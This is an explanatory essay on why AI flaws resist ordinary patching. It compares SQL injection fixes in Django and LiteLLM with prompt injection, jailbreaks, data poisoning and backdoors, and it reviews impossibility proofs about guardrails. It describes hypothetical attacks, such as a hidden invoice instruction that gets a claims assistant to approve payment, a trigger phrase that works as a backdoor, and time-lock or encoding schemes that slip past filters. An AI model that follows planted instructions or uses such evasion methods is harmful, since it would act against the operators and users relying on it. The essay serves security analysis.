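# Why AI systems resist traditional patching: opacity, non-determinism and vulnerabilities from data

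## How software is patched and what an AI system is made of

When someone finds a security flaw in ordinary software, the maker usually repairs it with a patch, a change to the product that removes the known vulnerability and that the maker can distribute to every user. This process works poorly for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, and an engineer who sees the model misbehave usually has no faulty line of code to correct. Some security engineers and AI researchers think that certain AI flaws will never have a patch, while others think that the security industry already knows how to cope with flaws of this kind. Much of the disagreement is about what an ordinary patch requires and which parts of an AI system meet those requirements.

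### One vulnerability from report to release

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a web form asks for a customer's name, and the site's code builds its query by adding whatever the visitor typed to the end of an incompleteSQL command. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database runs it as part of the command.

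The standard fix is the parameterised query, according to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The programmer writes the whole command in advance with a placeholder for the name, and the code passes the name to the database separately. The database then looks for a customer with exactly that name, whatever characters the visitor types. Placeholders cannot be used for a few parts of a query, such as table names and sort order. For those, OWASP recommends an allow-list, a fixed set of values that are the only ones the code accepts.

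In a 2025 case, a researcher using the name cyberstan found a way to inject SQL through Django, a widely used framework for building websites in Python. Django asks people to report vulnerabilities by private email, with a short description, a minimal working demonstration and the versions tested. Its volunteer security team acknowledges a report within three working days and aims to resolve it within 90 days.

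The flaw was in the code that joins search conditions with words such as AND and OR. If a site passed a visitor's search fields straight into Django's filter function, the visitor could also supply the joining word, which Django did not check. Walls (2025), a Django developer, wrote the repair on 24 September. It adds four lines to one file, which list the permitted joining words (an allow-list in OWASP's sense) and raise an error for anything else. The patch also includes a five-line regression test, which stays in the project and fails if a later change brings the flaw back. The test supplies the joining word "evil" and confirms that the error appears. A second patch, with five lines of code and its own test, blocks the joining-word argument one step earlier, at the filter function.

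Django's policy is to send the patch privately to operating-system vendors and other distributors about a week before publication. On the day of publication, the team applies the patch, issues new releases and posts a notice crediting the finder. This flaw became public on 5 November 2025 as CVE-2025-64459. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list that gives each known vulnerability in a product an identifier. Django's own foundation assigned this one, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-64459*, an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities. The entry at Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64459* (2025), classes the flaw as SQL injection, which is CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the companion list of types of weakness. Anyone running Django 5.2 could read in the INCIBE entry that versions before 5.2.8 had the flaw, and upgrade.

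### What the routine takes for granted

Walls could trace the cause to one class in one file, and a person could read the code and see why it was wrong. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the security profession's basic mental model in the same way, as a programmer's mistake that a programmer can correct with a relatively simple and localised change. The change in this case also had local effects, since a site that joined its conditions with AND or OR kept working as before.

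The test gives the same result on every run, so running it once is enough to show whether the word "evil" triggers the error. The check compares the joining word with a short list of allowed words, so it blocks "evil" and every other bad value, including those no attacker has thought of yet. Users can tell whether they have the fix because vendors number their versions and, as Lohn and Hoffman note, normally publish a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the file that reveals any tampering.

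Ordinary software does not always meet this standard. Django's developers have had to fix SQL injection through column aliases, the temporary names that a query gives to its results, several times. They fixed one such flaw in September 2025 and another, affecting MySQL and MariaDB databases, in October, which Django's release notes describe as a follow-up to a CVE from 2022. They fixed a further flaw affecting PostgreSQL in December, and one that used control characters in February 2026. Even after the four-line repair, the security team received more than one report suggesting that a neighbouring function needed the same check, as Walls recounts in *Q.create() doesn't validate connectors as Q.__init__() does*. The team had deliberately left that function unchanged because it is internal and developers are not supposed to pass user-controlled names to it.

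In an older case, Drupal (2014), the project behind a popular system for running websites, disclosed an SQL injection vulnerability in the component meant to prevent SQL injection. A security firm found it while auditing a customer's site and reported it on 16 September 2014, according to Linux Journal's *Drupageddon*. Drupal released the fixed version with the public notice on 15 October, and attackers were soon exploiting sites that had not upgraded.

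Some flaws in conventional computing have no clean patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, which gain speed by starting work before it is clear that a program needs it. That work leaves traces that other programs can measure. Networks on the Internet use BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, and the protocol has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true. Engineers regard Spectre as unpatchable in general, and BGP is too entrenched to replace. Lohn and Hoffman point out that fixes for Spectre and the related Meltdown vulnerability came slowly and made computers slower. The industry copes by patching particular exploits where it can, making attacks harder and putting several layers of defence around the weak component.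 Flaws without a patch are the exception in conventional software, and the dispute over AI is partly about whether they become the normal case there.

### The parts of a language-model system

An insurer's website might have an assistant that answers questions about claims and can approve small ones. The assistant is built around a language model, whose only operation is to take a sequence of tokens and compute a score for every token that might come next. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word.

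Those scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer starts with training data, a vast body of text drawn largely from the web. A training program has the model predict each next token in this text and, after each batch of predictions, uses gradient descent to adjust the weights slightly so that the actual next tokens would have scored higher. These adjustments spread each document's influence across many weights, where it mixes with the influence of many other documents. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, for instance to make it answer politely and refuse to help with fraud.

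Ordinary code turns the scores into text. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are in contention and that "yes" scores two points higher. At a temperature of 1 the reply begins with "yes" in about 88 percent of runs, and at 0.5 in about 98 percent. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single unlikely draw can send the whole answer in another direction. This is the main source of non-determinism, the property that the same input can give different outputs on different runs.

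The customer's question is only part of the model's input. The insurer has also written a system prompt, a standing text that describes the assistant's job and its limits. In many systems, another program searches a store of documents, here policy terms and past correspondence, and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can also use tools by outputting a request in an agreed format, for example to look up a claim or approve a payment. Surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt. The model receives the system prompt, question, documents and tool results as one long sequence of tokens.

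Sinha and colleagues describe most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and those layers can be patched in the usual way. LiteLLM, a program that passes an organisation's requests on to more than a hundred model providers, provided an example in April 2026. When checking whether a caller had a valid key, it inserted the key from the incoming request into the text of a database query, so someone with no key could inject SQL. According to OSV's advisory, *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), version 1.83.7 fixes this by passing the key as a separate parameter. In *Security Update*, the company's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, describe a familiar sequence: a report through their bug bounty programme, a review, a patch, a check that it worked, a stable release and then the public advisory.

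In *CVE-2026-42208*, the security firm Bishop Fox reproduced the attack and examined the repair. The repair changed two files and closed both routes by which a request could reach the faulty query, with no other change that an outsider could observe. A single timed request could show whether an installation had been repaired, because a vulnerable one took about six seconds to answer and a repaired one took less than a tenth of a second. Every assumption of the patching routine held in this case. The one weak point was speed, because attackers were at work within about 36 hours of the advisory.

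The code that searches documents, draws tokens and runs tools can be repaired in the same way, and so can the permissions that decide which payments the assistant may approve. Other parts are easy to change but hard to repair. The insurer can rewrite its system prompt or delete a bad document from its store in a minute. But a new sentence in the system prompt acts only through the model, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it the way a database applies a four-line check.

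The weights are the hardest part to patch. A company that runs its own model can replace the weights file for all its customers at once, with a new version number and a hash. But no engineer can write the change by hand, as Walls did. Engineers usually change the weights by training the model further, which alters a great many numbers at once and may affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. This can also be expensive. Lohn and Hoffman recount that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its GPT-3 model, considered correcting the data and retraining, and decided that the bug did not justify the estimated cost of $4.6 million. They add that many customers adapt a model to their own use, after which the version number is no longer enough to tell who is vulnerable. The maker of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot recall or update the downloaded copies.

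### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, often by a change people would not notice. For example, a model that classifies damage may label a dented car undamaged if someone adds a faint pattern of noise to the photograph. The weakness is so general that the usual reporting process did not work. The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, published a note that all classifiers trained by gradient descent are open to such inputs. The center then had to ask whom to notify, according to the current web edition of its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The inventors of gradient descent run none of the affected products, and nobody has a list of the developers who do.

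A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer who wants a forged doctor's letter might ask the assistant for one as a prop in a play.

In prompt injection, a model follows text in the material it is processing as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. A garage's invoice might contain an instruction for the assistant to approve the claim, written in white letters on a white page. As in SQL injection, data ends up working as a command. But a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre bases much of its advice on this difference.

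Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training or retrieval data to change the model's behaviour. For example, someone could fill public forums with false praise for a repair firm, hoping that developers will collect the pages and that later models will recommend the firm.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, put there by training or tampering, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoned data is one way to plant one. The assistant might judge claims sensibly but approve any claim that contains a particular odd phrase, whatever the amount. A tester who does not know the phrase would have little chance of finding the backdoor.

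### Four views and five questions

One view, which Lohn and Hoffman set out early, is that some AI vulnerabilities have no patch, so defenders should focus on mitigations, which make a vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. A second view treats AI flaws as ordinary software vulnerabilities, to be handled through the existing system of reports, identifiers and layered defence, though how well CVEs suit AI products is disputed. A third view is that developers can keep models repaired by updating them continually as new attacks appear. A fourth is that developers should leave the model as it is and limit what the system around it can do.

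People combine these. Sinha and colleagues argue for the second view, yet they call many AI vulnerabilities unpatchable, and they borrow from the fourth when they write that a secure system can have insecure components if it has proper controls. What divides the views is a set of questions on which evidence exists:

- Can anyone find a flaw inside the model and remove it there, as a programmer does with a faulty line?
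- Does a repair hold against attacks it was not built for, or only against the examples that prompted it?
- Can a developer test a repair when the same input gives different outputs?
- Can developers keep poisoned data out of training, or undo its effects afterwards?
- Can anyone make the material that a model retrieves while running safe for it to process?

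## The case that some AI vulnerabilities have no patch

Policy researchers and security agencies who think some AI flaws will never have a patch point to what repairs have cost and to how models work. Theorists have also tried to prove that every filter has a gap. The argument from how models work is strong, at least for prompt injection. The best-known proof is much weaker than its publicity suggests, because the fact it shows to be unprovable has nothing to do with whether a filter lets a prompt through.

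### Four differences and two old prices

Lohn and Hoffman published their brief in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. They compared flaws in ordinary software with flaws in machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data, and found four differences. Patches for machine learning often fix a flaw only partly, and do so at great expense or with a large loss of performance. Many systems stay vulnerable because the vendor cannot or will not fix a known flaw. A flaw can also be specific to one user. A phone's face recognition, for example, adapts to its owner, so an image that fools one phone may not fool another. Finally, demonstration attacks tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory, so publishing them helps attackers less than it would for ordinary software.

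Their examples include the winners of a competition to harden image classifiers against adversarial examples, who trained their model further on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and it still misclassified altered images more than half the time. They also cite the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining GPT-3.

The classifier figures come from a 2019 paper, and the $4.6 million is an outside estimate that Lambda, a cloud-computing company, published in June 2020. Both are too old to show what a repair would achieve or cost today, when developers release new versions of their models several times a year.

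The brief also points to early research suggesting that securing a model against one kind of attack can expose it to another. For example, a defence that stops attackers from altering an image to hide a tank may make it easier for them to make a tank appear where there is none. The model's owner might then be right to refuse the patch, whereas Django users faced no such trade-off when installing the four-line check on joining words.

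Lohn and Hoffman wanted security staff to tell users about flaws even when the vendor has no fix. By contrast, the policy of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was not to disclose vulnerabilities in software it considered vulnerable by design, reasoning that fixing a single flaw in such software brings no benefit. If governments applied this reasoning to machine learning, users would not hear about weaknesses in the systems they use.

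Lohn and Hoffman's judgement that attacks are impractical has held up worst. They were considering attacks such as painting a pattern on a missile launcher to hide it, which fails if a single camera frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher. Prompt injection, by contrast, needs only text. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that attackers have already used it to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot.

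### No boundary inside the prompt

The warning in that headline came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C (the NCSC keeps most staff surnames secret), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The case that some AI vulnerabilities can't be patched now rests mostly on the argument he made there.

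He starts with the parameterised query, which fixes SQL injection by separating data from commands. Cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, also long-known classes of flaw, come from the same confusion of data with instructions, and their fixes also keep the two apart.

A language model has no such separation to enforce, since it only scores the next token of a single sequence. Developers can train it to prioritize the system prompt, mark a document such as the garage's invoice as data, or scan the invoice for suspicious wording. David C objects that all these methods impose a distinction on a technology that does not make one. They make the model less likely to follow an instruction hidden in the invoice, but they cannot rule it out as a placeholder does in SQL.

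David C therefore prefers to think of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into doing something the program has permission to do but the attacker doesn't. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because the developer's instructions and the attacker's text influence it through the same channel.

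He concludes that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, one that persists after all mitigations are in place. Developers can make attacks less likely and limit the damage, chiefly with ordinary code that restricts what the model can do. If they cannot accept the remaining risk, he says they should consider not using a language model. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

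The argument can go further than David C takes it. A database only compares the customer's name with others, so it never has to interpret the name. The insurer's assistant has to read the invoice and use its contents to decide what to do next. It should approve a small repair and query a large one. An invoice can also contain legitimate instructions, such as which account to pay. If a boundary stopped the invoice from influencing the assistant's actions, the assistant couldn't do its job. So a model with a separate input for data would still have to judge which parts of the data to act on.

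Still, the conclusion is a forecast based on current models. David C writes that there is a "good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix, but he does not rule out a future model that tracks where each token came from and treats it accordingly. He also understates the problem of SQL injection when he calls it rare in websites today. Django's developers fixed several such flaws in the six months to February 2026, and LiteLLM's followed in April. But each of those flaws could be fixed completely once it was found, and nobody has yet produced a complete fix for prompt injection.

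The history of SQL injection also explains his urgency. Attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites already relied on a database and few had protected it. Victims included Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record. Safer defaults came only after about a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, but they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt.

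### Vassilev's theorem

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in a news release that one of its senior scientists had proved a more general result, that an attacker can always find some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. The trade press repeated the claim, for instance in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), in the May issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Vassilev endorses this reading of his proof in both the article and the release.

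The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, by which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. He supposes that an organisation has a policy $\Pi$ and writes $\Gamma_\Pi$ for the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. He also supposes a checker $C(T, p)$, a program that returns 1 if the statement $T$ is true and $p$ is a valid proof of it. His theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement $T$ such that

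$$C(T, p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The proof has four steps. Vassilev first shows that the set of blocked prompts is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member, and adding a harmless remark about the weather to the front of that prompt would give a longer one that is just as unacceptable.

He then picks a number $n$ and considers, for each blocked prompt $x$, the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". In other words, $x$ cannot be compressed to $n$ bits or fewer. A short program can print "ab" a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters has to contain nearly all of them. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer (at most $2^{n+1}-1$), and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

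Next he describes a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shorter ones first. When the checker accepts a proof that some $x$ has no program of $n$ bits or fewer, the search program outputs that $x$ and stops. The search program is short. It consists of a fixed part of $c$ bits and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. If $c$ is 10,000 and $n$ is a million, it has about 10,020 bits.

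Suppose the search program stops and outputs some $x$. Then a program of about 10,020 bits has output $x$, but the checker has accepted a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can do so. This is impossible if the checker accepts only true statements, so the search never ends. The checker therefore accepts no such proof for any blocked prompt, even though the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

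### From the theorem to the headline

The true statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether a filter lets the prompt through. By Vassilev's definition, every $x$ in the proof belongs to the set of prompts that the policy blocks. No step in the proof leads to his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

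The theorem cannot show that an attack always exists, because it also holds for systems that no attack can succeed against. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, the search program works as before, and the checker still cannot prove that any particular prompt is hard to compress. The theorem holds, yet no attack can succeed because nothing reaches the model. The theorem also holds for Django's four-line check, which rejects an unlimited number of joining words even though, for most of them, no checker could prove that a short program cannot output them.

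As an example of what a checker might verify, Vassilev's article gives "x is an adversarial prompt that $\Pi$ deems unacceptable", which is the kind of statement the headline requires. An unprovable truth about whether a prompt is harmful would at least concern the filter's task, but the one in the proof is about compressibility.

His version for real systems has the same gap. Real models have a context window, which limits the length of text they can take in, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Programs of $n$ bits or fewer may then be able to output every blocked prompt. If so, the statement about $x$ is false for every blocked prompt, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not accept the statement. But any sound checker rejects a false statement. A finite number of prompts also means that a table could in principle list the right decision for each.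 Vassilev notes that going through all the prompts that fit in a modern context window would take more resources than exist on Earth. That is a good reason to think the table is impossible in practice, but it is an argument about resources and does not depend on Gödel's work.

The headline follows from the theorem only with at least three more premises. The filter must let ordinary requests through, so it cannot block everything. Some harmful request must have a form that the filter cannot distinguish from an ordinary one. The model must also interpret the disguised request well enough to act on it.

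Vassilev argues informally for something like these premises. He points out that a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers have hidden requests in poems, in role-play and in pictures made of keyboard characters. He argues that a finite set of rules cannot handle the unlimited ambiguity of language. A finite set of rules can cover infinitely many inputs, as Django's does, but only where the rules can ignore what the input means. His examples are good evidence that filters for language cannot ignore meaning. His case rests on these examples and would be just as strong without the theorem.

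### Proofs that state their premises

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers, which are programs that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. It proves that a wrapper cannot simultaneously leave all safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every output safe. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, so that a safe prompt can be turned into an unsafe one without a jump.

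Each prompt has a risk score and counts as safe if that score is below a threshold $\tau$. A gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one passes through a prompt whose score is exactly $\tau$. The wrapper leaves every prompt below $\tau$ unchanged, and because it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it must also let the prompt at $\tau$ through unchanged.

A prompt exactly on the threshold is hardly a successful attack. Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that risk rises steeply beyond the threshold to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through. The theorem also does not cover a filter that refuses prompts outright, since such a filter may let one prompt through and reject another that is almost identical. Bhatt and colleagues list blocklists, classifiers, output filters, human review and changes to the model's training as outside their result, so it does not apply to many defences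 already in use.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues ask whether a filter can judge text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem of 1953, which establishes that no procedure can always decide from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore cannot reliably recognise all code that would act as malware. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

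They also have a result for outputs of limited length. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The model may have used that code, and the user may know how to reverse it. If the filter must forbid every encoded version of a forbidden text, it has to forbid the permitted text too. The only consistent filters are then those that permit everything or nothing.

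This strict result holds only if the model can apply any code the user describes and the filter sees only the output, not the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They note that models in 2023 often failed at such tasks, though they expected tools for running programs to help. The proof also counts codes that nobody could use. For example, some code turns a forbidden recipe into "Good morning", but a user would already need the recipe to design it.

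Two slower methods avoid this difficulty. If a filter permits even two different replies, a user could in principle have a capable model spell out a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 queries. Alternatively, a user who knows how a piece of ransomware is structured could ask for its parts in separate conversations, where each request looks innocent. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should borrow from computer security, by controlling access and monitoring users, instead of treating the problem as one that better classifiers can solve.

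*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its result on computing time. The filter in the paper has to accept ordinary prompts and run much faster than the model it protects. Both conditions are reasonable. A filter as powerful as the model would take about as much computing power to run, and its owner would also have to make sure the filter was safe.

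The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, and picks a starting number $r$ and a number of steps $t$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after squaring $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and dividing by $n$. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only $n$ must do all the squarings one after another. The maker can first replace the exponent $2^t$ by its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, for example, the exponent 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, so the solution is $2^4=16$. Everyone else has to square ten times to arrive at 16. In a serious puzzle, $t$ is so large that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

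In this construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. A program that writes ordinary prompts needs random digits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker supplies these digits instead. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

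This proof includes every premise that the headline about Vassilev's theorem needs: the filter has to let ordinary requests through, it cannot tell the harmful one apart from them, and the model can act on the harmful one. But it shows only that such models can exist. Nobody has shown that commercial models decode prompts like this, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had seemed only theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

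Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's output, even filters with more computing power than the model. For this result, they assume that harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their conclusion is also limited to filters outside the model that have no access to its weights. A repair inside the model might still be possible, although related cryptographic methods can hide a backdoor there too.

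### A gatekeeper that errs on the safe side

AI agents raise a more specific problem, because they write programs and then ask to run them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper must back every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He proves that, for a rule such as "never perform the forbidden action", such evidence can show that every unsafe program is unsafe but cannot show that every safe program is safe.

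One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle tested it for up to a million steps and it did nothing wrong, but that doesn't show what it would do on the next step. A gatekeeper able to clear every safe program could also determine whether any given computation will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

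The theorem adds less to the case against patches than its title suggests, because the errors it makes unavoidable can all be on the side of caution. A gatekeeper that runs only programs it can prove safe lets no forbidden action through, though it also rejects some harmless programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way. The theorem also applies to programs written by people, so it cannot explain why AI flaws should be harder to patch than others. A chatbot's filter differs from such a verifier because it has no comparable safe option, since nobody knows how to prove that an English sentence is harmless.

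If every program must finish within an hour, the gatekeeper can check a program by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this. Someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any verdict on that program that arrives well before the hour is up will be wrong.

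### Whether an attacker can afford to find the gap

Programs like that are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, and a sixteen-step test missed 2.9 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He then wrote a program against each of eight gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that used the whole time limit judged its program correctly, but the other seven were wrong at every limit he tried. A low error rate on ordinary inputs is therefore poor evidence of how well a defence will work against someone who has studied it.

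Even so, a system can be secure in practice when a successful attack on it exists. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but encryption is useful because finding the key would take too long. The same reasoning could apply to prompts. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, an attacker spends $c/q$ on average to succeed once. At one cent per attempt and a success rate of one in 10,000, that is $100. At one in a billion, it is $10 million, and few people would pay that much to have a chatbot forge a doctor's letter.

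Vassilev's practical advice aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. He notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. In NIST's release he recommends that organisations use red teams to look for working attacks before real attackers do, and keep updating their guardrails against what the teams find. They should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. This advice is sensible whether or not the headlines about the theorem are right.

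It is less clear whether anyone can reach that point. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their costs fall over time. David C suggests logging failed attempts to use tools, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining a prompt. Vassilev observes that attackers soon reuse an exploit against one company's system on others with the same weakness, and a $10 million search that opens a thousand systems costs $10,000 per system.

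No theorem shows how much work an attack on a commercial language model would take, whereas a cipher's designers can say how many keys an attacker would have to try. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the attack takes little work because the attacker knows the shortcut to the puzzle, but the model is artificial. Vassilev's theorem does not estimate an attack's difficulty. The only estimates for models that people use come from trying to break them.

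## The case for treating AI flaws as ordinary software vulnerabilities

Security staff manage vulnerabilities even though they rarely know how much work an attack would take. They collect reports, rank them, tell the people affected and distribute whatever fix or workaround exists. People who regard AI systems as software want to adapt this routine to AI instead of building a new one. Dempsey and Grotto, in the Stanford University working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, argue that this would also alert the many organisations that adopt AI without knowing its weaknesses. So far the routine has worked well for single exploits against particular products but badly for weaknesses that all models share, and it barely reaches models that people have already downloaded.

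### If machine-learning flaws had CVE numbers

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with a thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. They worked at the institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center, whose note on adversarial examples covers every classifier trained by gradient descent. The note has no CVE number, but they imagined that it had one and followed it through the stages of an ordinary vulnerability report.

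At intake, an analyst ranks the report, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 for the reasonable worst case. An attacker could exploit this flaw over a network with little effort, without an account or any action by a user. In the worst case, the classifier helps steer a car, and an altered image makes the car crash. Even if no secrets leak, the score is 10.0. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs would get the same score, because the CVE number applies to the algorithm rather than to any one use of it. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault, since people already complained that it suited medical devices and industrial controls poorly.

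The next stage is analysis, which begins with checking whether the organisation runs anything affected. Companies already struggle to list the software libraries inside their products. A list of learning algorithms would be harder to compile, especially if vendors treated their choice of algorithm as a trade secret. Analysts also look for the cause and a countermeasure, and here the cause was still a research question. Security staff can often protect a vulnerable system without a fix, for instance by keeping a file-sharing service off the public Internet. But Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion of how to shield a learning algorithm similarly.

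Coordination would be difficult because, as CERT's staff had already found, nobody knows whom to notify. Disclosure customs would also clash, since Django's team warns distributors about a week before it publishes a flaw, while machine-learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone.

In the last stage, response, companies find their vulnerable machines with scanners, which identify a product's version and look it up in the list of CVEs. Scanners can't detect which algorithm trained a model, so the new CVE numbers might have no practical effect. Alternatively, owners might learn exactly which of their systems are vulnerable but have no patch to install. Spring and colleagues thought this knowledge would still be useful, because owners could then restrict access to the system or reconsider whether they need it.

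They also checked the CVE Program's rules and concluded that the note should get a CVE number. The rules allow a single CVE for a design that nobody can implement securely, and the list already had an entry for MD5, a broken cryptographic algorithm. Several analysts at the center disagreed because many organisations have to fix every flaw with a CVE promptly, and for this one they could only add layers of defence. These analysts preferred a CWE entry, which doesn't require a prompt fix. The paper doesn't resolve the disagreement.

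A second version of the experiment assigned CVE numbers to the trained models rather than to the algorithm. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular programs for detecting people in images. If those programs' models had a CVE, analysts could give specific advice, such as requiring uniforms at a guarded site or switching to infrared cameras. But at the time every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open CVE. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred such entries a year, compared with about 20,000 CVEs of all kinds in 2019. That estimate looks far too low now that people publish so many adapted versions of each open-weight model.

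### Separating the class from the exploit

Sinha and colleagues propose resolving the argument over CVEs and CWEs by treating an unpatchable AI flaw as a class, like a CWE, and each specific exploit of it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE. Prompt injection, for example, would be a class. If a hidden line in a garage's invoice could make a commercial claims assistant approve a payment, that would be a CVE in the product. The vendor could fix that vulnerability by changing the product, even if prompt injection in general remained unsolved.

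Sinha and colleagues want one system for AI and other software because attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the AI or the software around it. They cite a review of 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the conventional teams had attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning a system or analysing its ordinary vulnerabilities. Either kind of team could therefore miss an attack that combines AI flaws with ordinary ones. They also point out that conventional red teams have already adapted to the Internet, cloud services and connected devices.

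The scheme lets organisations track repairs without claiming to have eliminated the whole class of vulnerability. However, a closed CVE means less for an AI system than it did for Django, because a vendor who blocks one hidden instruction may leave a slightly different one working. The CVE number does not show how much of the class the repair covers.

The chip maker NVIDIA would keep models out of the CVE list almost entirely. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests, whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is nearly always no. In its view, when a jailbreak works, the model is computing as designed, and the application around it has failed to control access or check for hostile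 input. NVIDIA's one exception is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because then a particular file is compromised and users can look for it.

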